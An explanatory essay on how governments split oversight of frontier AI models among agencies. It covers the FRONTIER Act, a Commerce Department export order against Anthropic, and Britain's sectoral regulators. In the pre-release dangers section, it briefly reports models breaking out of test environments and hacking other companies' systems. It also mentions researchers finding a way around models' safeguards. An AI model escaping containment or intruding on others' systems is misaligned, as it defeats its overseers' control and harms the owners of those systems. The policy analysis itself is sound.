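# Dividing oversight of frontier AI models among government agencies

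## Why several agencies have a claim on the same AI model

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and laws usually identify such models by the computing power used to train them. General-purpose models can do many tasks, and companies can build them into many products. The same model may draft letters for an insurer, tutor schoolchildren and look for weak points in a computer network. But governments mostly organise regulation by field of activity. One agency supervises banks and another approves medicines, each with its own statute and specialists.

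Governments that want to oversee frontier models therefore have to decide which public body does what. They can give a central authority power over the models themselves, whatever people use them for, or they can rely on sectoral regulators, the agencies that already hold power over one field each. Countries have taken both approaches. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 101 laws, bills and guidelines from places such as Brazil, India, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Twenty-five of them govern a single sector, and these come from ten of the jurisdictions. The other ten jurisdictions use only instruments that address AI in general.

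### From developer to user

The company that makes a model is its developer, and a company that uses the model in a product or service is a deployer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats these companies and the many others involved as a network, in which one organisation is "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work. Chip makers are far upstream, followed by cloud companies, suppliers of training data and the developers. The firms that build applications, the businesses that buy them and the people who use them are downstream. Starting from 36 developers, the researchers collected more than 13,000 public documents and extracted links among about 9,700 organisations. Coverage is densest around the large developers, where the search began, so there are probably many more hospitals, shops and banks at the far end than the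 map shows.

In practice, the roles overlap. OpenAI is a research laboratory, a supplier of models to other firms and the deployer of its own chatbot. A hospital may buy a tool from a software company, which rents the model from a developer, which in turn rents computers from a cloud company. Cen and colleagues observe that responsibility for a system fragments when so many organisations jointly produce it.

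Most deployers hold no copy of the model. Their products send text to the developer's computers and receive an answer, so when the developer replaces the model, every product that relies on it can change its behaviour the same day, even if the deployer changes no code. Deployers can often ask to stay on an older version, but developers eventually retire old versions. When anyone can download a model's weights, the deployer runs its own copy and is exposed to new defects only when it installs a new version. However, the developer cannot remove a defect from the thousands of copies already downloaded.

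A small number of AI models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread through all of these applications at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this as a single point of failure. Even models that different companies developed separately may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) adds that no single financial firm can see or remove this shared dependency on its own.

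The harm from a model failure depends partly on how deployers prepare. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI systems, most application developers keep a backup with a second provider ready to take over, and each provider maintains several families of models that fail in different ways. These arrangements protect well against an outage, which everyone notices within minutes. They help much less when the model keeps running but gives some wrong answers, because nothing prompts the deployer to switch.

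In a hypothetical case, a developer updates a widely used model on a Monday night. The developer's customers include a software company whose tool suggests drug doses to hospital staff and a bank whose assistant answers customers' questions about their accounts. Both products place instructions and records ahead of the user's question. The hospital tool supplies the patient's weight and kidney function, and the bank's assistant includes a rule that it may discuss only the account of the customer who has logged in. The update makes the model worse at following this material when the text is long. By Tuesday noon, the hospital tool is giving some wrong doses, and the bank's assistant has shown a few customers other people's account data. The fault in both cases lies in the model, and neither the software company nor the bank has changed anything.

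To each institution, the event looks local. A pharmacist sees a dosing error, and the bank's security staff see a privacy breach. They report to different authorities and have no reason to think of each other. Only the developer is well placed to connect the two events, and only if its customers complain to it or it looks for problems itself.

The remedies also differ in reach. The hospital can switch the tool off, and the software company can go back to the previous version of the model if the developer still offers it. Either step protects patients, but not the bank or anyone else whose product runs on the same update. A repair by the developer protects nearly all of them at once.

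### The powers that can be divided

Oversight is a bundle of separate powers, and a legislature can hand them to different bodies:

- setting standards, which means deciding in advance what a model or product must do, such as how often a dosing tool may err;
- demanding information, for example test results or reports of accidents;
- testing, where the agency's own staff or a laboratory of its choosing examine the model;
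- licensing, under which a company may not supply the model until an agency has agreed;
- ordering corrections, by making a company repair, restrict or withdraw what it supplies;
- punishing, through fines or prosecution after a breach.

Legislatures sometimes separate these powers on purpose. In American workplace safety, one agency writes the standards and inspects employers, and a separate commission hears the resulting cases. The administrative law scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi explain in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) that Congress divided the work so that the body judging a case would be independent of the body bringing it. Other separations do more harm. For example, an agency that can order a correction but cannot demand information must wait for someone to report a problem.

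For the hospital and the bank, existing US law is clearest about the product. The table lists what the main federal agencies could do on that Tuesday.

| Agency | The hospital tool or the bank's assistant | The model underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | If the tool counts as a medical device: can inspect its maker, require reports of injuries and order a recall | No clear power over a model that its developer does not offer for medical use |
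| Federal bank regulators | Can examine the bank and order it to correct unsafe practices | Can arguably examine the developer's service to the bank; no clear power to order a change for other customers |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can demand information from the tool's commercial maker and order an end to unfair or deceptive practices; has no such power over banks | The same powers over the developer, case by case and after the event |
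| Department of Commerce | No specific power over either product | Restricted foreign access to two models in June 2026 through export licensing, on a disputed legal basis |

Several of these entries could be challenged. The FDA's authority depends on a product's intended use, and in 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the device category if a clinician can independently review the basis of its advice. Bank regulators would rely on the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which lets them examine outside companies that perform certain services for banks. Congress had bookkeeping and cheque sorting in mind, and supplying a general-purpose model may not count. The FTC has broad authority, but it has to show that a practice was unfair or deceptive, and an update made in good faith that went wrong may be neither.

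On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

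The warning began with security researchers at Amazon, who had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Secretary of the Treasury, and the Secretary of Commerce then issued the order. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over limits on how its models could be used. Three departments, none of them an AI regulator, thus dealt with the same developer over its models within about four months.

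Commerce lifted the ban on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In effect, the department used a licensing power to get the company to correct a problem. It is unsettled whether the department had that power, because the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question into a model on an American server. A customer of Anthropic's sued on June 23, arguing that no statute authorized the order. Export licensing would also be poorly suited to the hospital and the bank, since keeping foreigners away from a model would not correct the doses.

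The government may have other powers over models that outsiders cannot yet assess. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's framework for frontier models as a de facto licensing system. In mid-October 2026 the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered. The Commerce Department also houses an AI safety centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff now also report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

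### Overlap, gap and turf conflict

Overlap means that two or more agencies have legal power over the same conduct. For example, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law. A gap is harmful conduct over which no agency has power, or which each agency leaves to another. Critics of American financial regulation pointed out that five federal agencies shared the field, yet certain nonbank financial firms still escaped regulation. A turf conflict is a dispute between agencies over who may act, or an agency's refusal to share power or information to protect its role. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates securities, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates futures, and both claimed authority over security futures, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a later date.

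When two agencies have authority over the same matter, it can happen that neither acts. In *Duplicative Delegations*, Marisam (2011) found many provisions in US law that could reasonably be read as giving two agencies the same authority, and he argued that the most common result is for an agency to leave the matter alone. Both the FDA and the FTC could pursue the maker of the dosing tool, for example, and each might wait for the other. Scholars disagree about whether overlap is on balance a waste or a safeguard.

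Freeman and Rossi think the usual word for all this, "redundancy", hides too much. They distinguish four ways in which Congress shares out authority:

- Overlapping functions: Congress gives essentially the same task to more than one agency. Antitrust is the example, although even here the two agencies are not copies of each other. The Justice Department can bring criminal cases, while the FTC tends to seek orders about future conduct.
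- Related assignments: each agency has a distinct part of a larger scheme, usually its own product, sector or territory. Fifteen federal agencies play some part in food safety. The FDA sets standards for most foods, the Department of Agriculture for meat, poultry and processed eggs, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticide residues.
- Interacting assignments: agencies with different main missions have to cooperate on particular tasks. Border patrol on federal land involves law enforcement officers, the managers of parks and grazing land, and the service that protects endangered species.
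- Concurrence: nothing may happen until every agency agrees. A power line across federal land may need the approval of several agencies, any one of which can block it.

The hospital and bank examples mainly involve related assignments. The FDA and the bank regulators oversee different products, and each could do its own job properly while the faulty model kept running everywhere else. Freeman and Rossi warn that related assignments can worsen systemic risk where authority is badly fragmented and no agency is responsible for the whole. Their example is finance, where Congress responded in 2010 by creating a council of the existing regulators and left most of those regulators as they were. AI is probably a harder case because the financial agencies shared a subject, whereas medical device reviewers and bank examiners have had little reason to talk to each other.

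### Why legislatures divide power, and why the division lasts

US agencies share authority in many areas besides AI. Farhang and Yaver (2016), in *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, found that the average US law from 1947 to 2008 empowered almost three executive agencies and contained about two and a half clauses that gave the same regulatory activity to more than one body. McCann and Shipan (2022) found that more than 99 percent of major laws up to 2016 delegated power to agencies, and that the number of agencies per law had risen over time.

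Farhang and Yaver trace the pattern to party conflict. When different parties hold Congress and the presidency, Congress splits up the implementation of a law to keep more control over it. *All Their Eggs in One Basket?* (2018) describes two laws that fit this view poorly. A 1948 tax law relied on the Treasury alone although government was divided, and a 2005 budget law spread the work over thirteen agencies although one party held both Congress and the presidency. The paper attributes the difference to the ideological distance between the House and the Senate, which was small in 1948 and large in 2005. The two accounts are compatible, since both imply that lawmakers who disagree are more likely to divide authority among agencies.

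Freeman and Rossi offer a wider set of explanations. Each congressional committee oversees particular agencies and wants them to get a share of any new power, since its members can then claim credit for popular decisions and blame other committees' agencies for unpopular ones. In 2009, for example, the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that the Department of Agriculture, rather than the EPA, certify farmers' contributions to a proposed carbon market. Congress may also have more public-spirited motives, such as wanting the expertise of several agencies or hoping that an industry will find it harder to capture two regulators than one.

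Another explanation is bargaining, which Freeman and Rossi illustrate with a spatial model devised by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast. Applied to car emissions, the model plots possible rules on a chart, with one axis for how strictly a rule protects the environment and the other for how far it protects established car makers. The President, the House and the Senate each have an ideal point on the chart and will accept any rule closer to it than the existing one. The rules that all three would accept form a small zone. An environmental agency acting alone would choose a rule on one side of the zone, and a transport agency acting alone would choose one on the other. If lawmakers empower both, the agencies have to settle somewhere between their positions, and some of the possible compromises fall inside the zone. Dividing the power is then the lawmakers' only option other than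 paying for a new agency or doing nothing. The model explains why lawmakers might choose division, but the agencies could still settle outside the zone.

Much of the overlap is also accidental. Congress adds powers to old statutes piece by piece over decades, and courts add more. When the Supreme Court held in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, it created a potential overlap between the EPA's power over car emissions and another agency's power over fuel economy. Freeman and Rossi write that nobody in Congress may be willing to vote again for the resulting system, even though members voted for every part of it.

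The division tends to last once it is in place, whatever its origin. Congressional committees give up oversight reluctantly, agencies fight for their budgets, and the groups they serve defend them. In 2010 Congress rejected proposals to merge the securities and futures regulators, and its food safety reform soon afterwards kept oversight split among the food agencies. Presidents have more reason to consolidate agencies but cannot do so on a large scale without Congress. The major exception in the half-century before Freeman and Rossi wrote was the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress assembled from scores of agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Disputes over who handles drug trafficking and immigration continued even after that merger.

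How a division arose affects what can be done about it. Freeman and Rossi expect members of Congress to resist attempts to undo split authority, including attempts at coordination, when they benefit from the split, but members may welcome coordination when the split is accidental. The present American division over AI models looks largely accidental. The FTC's founding statute dates from 1914, the bank service law from 1962 and the export control law from 2018, and their drafters were not deciding how to divide responsibility for a model used in both hospitals and banks. That leaves some room for cooperation among existing agencies. A new statute on frontier models, however, would more likely name several agencies than one, judging by the record since 1947, because every committee with an agency to promote would help write it.

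## The case for one authority over the most capable models

Major American laws usually divide power among several agencies, but the most detailed House bill on frontier AI in 2026 would give most of its new powers to one department. The argument for a central authority has four premises: some dangers arise before anyone uses a model in a particular sector, the developer is best placed to correct a faulty model, few people know how to examine these models, and one set of tests costs less than many. All four are at least partly true, but they support a narrower authority than the phrase "AI regulator" suggests.

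Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues made an early version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that abilities spread quickly once one developer has them. They proposed safety standards, duties to register and report, and some means of enforcement, possibly licensing, but left open which agency should be responsible. OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful models that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the federal government later came to worry more about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

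### Dangers before release

A sectoral regulator's power usually begins when someone in its sector uses a product. A model in training has no such user, but a thief can copy it, its developer can use it internally, and it can reach other companies' computers during a test. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing in August 2026 for new rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Representative Sara Jacobs made a similar point that November in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), complaining that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Regulators of banks and medicines have no obvious way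 to prevent such breakouts and hacks.

Breaking into a computer is already a crime, and the Justice Department can investigate it without an AI statute. But prosecutors act after the damage is done, and they usually have to show that a person intended the break-in, which is difficult if a model found the way in by itself.

A better objection is that the premise only justifies giving some agency power over how developers train, test and guard their models. It does not show that this agency should also supervise the models' uses, where much of the everyday harm occurs, or take any powers from the FDA or the bank regulators.

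### What the developer can fix

After the hypothetical Monday update, an agency with power over the developer could protect both the hospital and the bank with one order to repair the model. Without such an agency, each regulator would have to find and deal with the affected products in its own field, and some businesses may have no regulator paying attention.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan took the focus on developers further by proposing rules that apply to the company instead of to each model or use. A trigger such as the company's spending on AI research would determine which companies are covered. The regulator would look at how the company guards, tests and internally uses its models, and would not have to decide whether each new model counts. A spending trigger would also avoid relying on training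 computation, which is an imperfect guide to danger because developers can get better results from the same model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. But a spending trigger would miss a small company that has copied or stolen a dangerous model.

A developer may be able to repair its model without knowing what needs repair. For example, it may not know how often the model gets a dose wrong for patients with poor kidney function, and a central authority that watches developers would not know either. Some repairs also help one group of users but harm another. If the developer made the model answer fewer questions about drug doses, members of the public might be safer, but the hospital tool could stop working. The hospital's supplier may also have a cheaper fix, such as checking every dose against a fixed table before showing it to staff.

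A central authority would therefore need regular reports from the places where people use the models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the legal scholar Daniel Ho and two colleagues had found that testing before release cannot identify every risk, and Ho urged lawmakers to supplement a Senate bill that relied on such testing with a system for reporting harmful events.

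### Scarce experts and shared tests

Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires people who understand both the model and the weapon, and often requires access to secret information. OpenAI argues in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence. If Congress asked twenty agencies to hire AI specialists, the agencies would compete for them with each other and with the developers, and most would probably hire only a few.

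But the government's nuclear weapons experts work mainly in the Departments of Energy and Defense, its disease experts work mainly in the health agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security does much of the civilian cybersecurity work. A central authority would have to borrow these experts or hire its own. So the premise supports pooling the specialists in AI models, who could then work with experts in other agencies.

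Putting oversight in one agency also creates a single point of failure in the government, as a widely used model does in the economy. The existing federal testing centre is small, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November. Those problems matter more if no other agency can examine a model. A second agency would cost more, but a president who wanted to stop an inconvenient finding would have to pressure two agencies.

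A related worry is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. An authority over frontier models would deal with a few very large companies and would recruit from the same small group of specialists. On the other hand, journalists and members of Congress can watch one agency more easily than twenty, and they know whom to blame. Still, a central statute gives developers a single text to influence. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the main House bill and wrote that it would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

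Sharing tests would avoid duplicate work on some questions. A model's ability to help design a pathogen, for example, is the same whether a bank or a school uses it. If ten agencies each examined five developers on that question, the developers would undergo fifty examinations to produce five answers. But a bank regulator would learn almost nothing about privacy from a test of drug doses, so a single authority would still have to run both tests or leave them to others. And if every agency relies on one result, an error in that test affects all of them.

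Many of the tests are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a response to OpenAI's blueprint, points out that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. An agency legally required to test models would first have to develop those methods.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, goes further than any other bill in setting out a central authority. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill went first to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and part of it also went to the Science Committee.

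A model falls under the bill if its training, including later fine-tuning by the developer, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. A developer's duties depend on its size. Revenue and AI spending are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliates. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

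| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
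| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the plan and safeguards are adequate |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, puts the top tier at roughly five companies. It also welcomes the spending test as a way to catch laboratories with modest revenue and very large budgets, which is only partly right because a developer must also meet the revenue test. A laboratory that spends $5 billion but has no product to sell would stay in the lowest tier, unless an affiliate brought in the revenue. It would have to report incidents but would not have to register with the government or give it a plan.

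Under the bill, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules, receive the incident reports and license the verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, who would have no fixed term or other protection from dismissal. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with too little computation to meet the thresholds, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

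The verifiers are private bodies, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. To get a licence, a verifier has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The process then runs as follows:

1. The developer hires a verifier and gives it access to records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, listing weaknesses and recommending corrections.
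3. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do, and the verifier has seven more to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion.

If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time. But the bill mostly requires developers to respond to recommendations. Whether they must also follow them would depend partly on rules the Under Secretary has yet to write.

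In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards in the statute because methods can then change as the models do. But each developer chooses its own verifier, and the top tier has so few companies that losing one client could ruin a verifier, which gives it a reason to be lenient. The bill discourages leniency by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. However, the bill weakens this deterrent by shielding verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

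Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should assess frontier models at first because no independent private market for assessments exists yet. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, would let approved private firms take over gradually. In a related proposal, it would have the government examine developers directly and assign some audits itself, which would reduce auditors' incentive to please the developers they audit. The Institute for Security and Technology also argues that government assessors could be faster and more independent, since they would have only about five laboratories to assess.

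The Attorney General would handle ordinary enforcement, along with state attorneys general who opt in. They could seek up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making new findings. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

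### Other agencies under the bill

The emergency power is exclusive, so no other department or official, including the President, may restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department itself could no longer use export licensing for that purpose, which might rule out a repeat of its June order against Anthropic. Developers would gain a known procedure, with a written order and a hearing, but the public would have no second agency to step in when the first does not act.

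Sectoral regulators would keep their ordinary powers. The FDA could still recall a dosing tool for giving wrong doses, because the ground for the recall is not catastrophic risk. Cases that are both sectoral and catastrophic are less clear. If bank regulators learned that a model could break into payment systems, they might order banks to stop using it. The order would be addressed to banks, but it would also limit the developer's ability to supply the model, and the exclusivity clause covers actions with that purpose or effect. The developer could therefore argue in court that the order is unenforceable.

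The bill has no provision for sharing information with sectoral regulators. Incident reports go to the Under Secretary and to any state attorney general who has asked to receive them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The Under Secretary must restrict access to personnel with a specific need to know. That might include an FDA reviewer, but the Under Secretary doesn't have to check whether anyone at the FDA needs the reports. California's attorney general could therefore have a right to see the reports when the FDA has none.

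The same omission affects the standard that verifiers apply. They must judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Those benefits include better diagnoses and cheaper banking, yet the bill gives the agencies with expertise in these fields no formal part in the judgment.

An earlier version of the plan covered cooperation in more detail. In June, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) listed agencies that the federal testing centre would work with, including the Departments of Justice, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security. It named no health or financial regulator, though it allowed for other agencies "as appropriate". The House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill that month that would write the testing centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security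 center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That bill could restore some of the cooperation.

### Rival choices of agency

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, develop safety standards in coordination with other relevant federal agencies. Under her proposal, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met those standards. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires a developer to publish its report by the time it releases the model, but not to get anyone's approval. NIST has little experience of enforcement, however, so Congress would have to give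 it new powers or have another body act on failed audits.

The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs outlined with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has similar tools to the FRONTIER Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. The sponsors' announcement does not name the agency that would hold these powers. Beyer said they were still taking advice on the text and working with the committees of jurisdiction, which will have views on which agency to choose. The two bills differ more clearly on state law. The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections, whereas the FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on developers covering catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

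Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy for the bill that Ho criticised. The department runs some of the world's most powerful computers and has long done national security research. Biometric Update predicted that civil liberties groups and industry would question why an energy agency, rather than a new independent commission, should approve AI models.

| Proposal | Leading body | Strongest power over a model |
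|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary and Under Secretary of Commerce | Emergency suspension of development, release or internal use |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not named in the sponsors' announcement | Emergency power to stop a dangerous model |
| Cantwell framework | NIST, for the standards | No release before an independent audit |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Approval before release |

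In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. The on-site evaluators would resemble the examiners US regulators station at the largest banks. They could see problems that never appear in a written report, but after years in a company's offices they may also come to share its outlook.

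### The Monday update under the FRONTIER Act

The wrong doses and the leaked account data would probably fall outside the bill. A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, escaped control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it. A model that misreads long patient records has done none of these things, so the definition would probably not apply even if more than 50 patients died.

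The developer would therefore have no duty to report the event as a critical safety incident. It might not have had to publish anything about the update either, because the bill requires a new report only when a change in a model's deployment is significant enough to call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order. The FDA might get some help from the registry, since each large developer must name a contact for inquiries under the Act, but the published list would omit the contact details.

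Congress could widen the definition to cover any serious defect in a frontier model. The Under Secretary could then order the repair that protects both the hospital and the bank. But the Under Secretary would also have to decide how often a dosing tool may err, and the people who know most about that are at the FDA.

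## The case for leaving AI to the regulators of each sector

Supporters of a sectoral approach would let the medical regulator answer the dosing question and act on the answer. They argue that most harm from AI depends on what people use it for. A model that gets one calculation in a thousand wrong may be a good homework helper but a dangerous dosing tool, and someone who examines only the model cannot know how it will be used. The tolerable error rate varies even within one hospital, where staff can accept far more mistakes in meeting summaries than in drug doses.

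The benefits also depend on use. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that only about 9 percent of consumers use traditional financial advice. Many people who ask a chatbot about their pension would otherwise have asked nobody. To judge whether the chatbot does more good than harm, a regulator has to compare the chatbot's mistakes with those people make on their own. The FCA has surveys, complaints and specialists to help it do this, but a regulator of models would have to borrow them.

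Sectoral regulators also already have legal powers. The FCA's rules apply to activities such as giving investment advice, whether the company is a bank, a technology firm or, in Mills's example, a dentist. A firm that gives regulated advice through AI must meet the same tests as one that employs human advisers. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals answerable for parts of a firm's business. These rules don't refer to a particular technology, so the FCA does not have to rewrite them whenever a developer releases a model.

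A new agency would take years to set up. The British government proposed its online safety rules in April 2019, they became law in October 2023, and the first major duties on platforms took effect in March 2025. This took almost six years even though an existing regulator, Ofcom, was in charge. However, sectoral regulators face a similar wait when they lack a power that only Parliament can give them.

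A new agency might also add another layer of rules. A British bank already answers to the FCA for how it treats customers, to the Prudential Regulation Authority for its financial soundness and to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for its use of personal data. This objection is weaker if the new agency regulates only AI developers, because the bank would not have to deal with the agency.

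### Supporters in Britain and the United States

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a Labour peer who has served as a technology minister, said that under the British approach AI systems are "regulated at the point of use by regulators who understand their ...". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds a similar view. Its chair, Ashley Alder, said in the announcement of the Mills Review that relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime had been critical to keeping pace with AI. In October 2026 Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that it would not advocate new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). She called this "the appropriate proportionate response".

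In the United States, a bipartisan House task force endorsed a sectoral structure in December 2024. Its chairman, Jay Obernolte, later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is compatible with that position because it leaves the FDA and the bank regulators their ordinary powers. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing agencies with expertise in their fields. Three months later, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models directly. So an administration that prefers sectoral regulators for everyday uses may still want power over the model itself when it sees a threat to national security.

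### How British regulators apply common principles

Britain adopted its present approach in a 2023 white paper, which set out five principles for regulators to apply within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The last means that people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and obtain a remedy.

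The principles have no legal force and give regulators no new powers, so each regulator has to implement them through powers it already holds. For fairness, the ICO can use data protection law, which requires organisations to process personal data fairly, while the FCA can ask whether a bank's AI assistant gives some groups of customers worse outcomes. In 2024 the government asked leading regulators to publish their plans, and the FCA responded by matching its existing rules to each principle. The government of the time considered a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, but did not enact one.

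The white paper also provided for a central function, a team of officials in the department then responsible for technology. It was to watch for risks that cross sectors, find gaps between regulators, issue guidance to them and assess whether the system was working. It could tell ministers that nobody was responsible for a problem, but it could not order a regulator to take the problem on or a developer to fix it.

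The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, supported the sectoral approach but found that many regulators lacked the money, powers and technical staff to carry it out. The government had allocated £10 million to build up regulators' abilities, a small fraction of what it allocated to its AI safety institute. Some fields, such as educational technology, had no regulator. A school's AI tutor might still come under data protection or consumer law, but no specialist body was responsible for whether it taught children correctly.

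### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Four regulators coordinate much of their digital work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the ICO and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, founded it in July 2020. The FCA became a full member in 2021. The forum has a small staff and publishes an annual work plan, but no statute created it and it has no regulatory powers.

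Much of its output is research and shared advice. In 2022 the members published joint papers on the benefits and harms of algorithms and on ways to audit them. From April 2024 they ran a one-year pilot called the AI and Digital Hub. A company with a question that concerned at least two of the regulators could submit it once and receive a joint reply, so it did not have to reconcile separate answers. The advice was informal and did not bind the regulators.

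The forum cannot write rules, investigate companies or overrule a member. If the FCA and the ICO disagree about what a bank should do, they have to settle it between themselves. The forum also cannot make one regulator give another an incident report, and confidentiality laws sometimes prevent a willing regulator from sharing one. In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended giving cooperation between digital regulators a statutory basis, but the government kept the forum voluntary.

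Mills calls the existing coordination excellent but recommends that the members work together more closely on AI and consumer protection, and that they consider how to involve regulators outside the group. The second recommendation matters for the hospital because the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, is not a member.

### Legislation in late 2026

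Britain has no general AI statute and no law specific to frontier models. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That September, the Tony Blair Institute wrote that the government was drafting a bill that would reportedly make developers' voluntary safety commitments binding. More than two years later, the government had not delivered the promised regulation.

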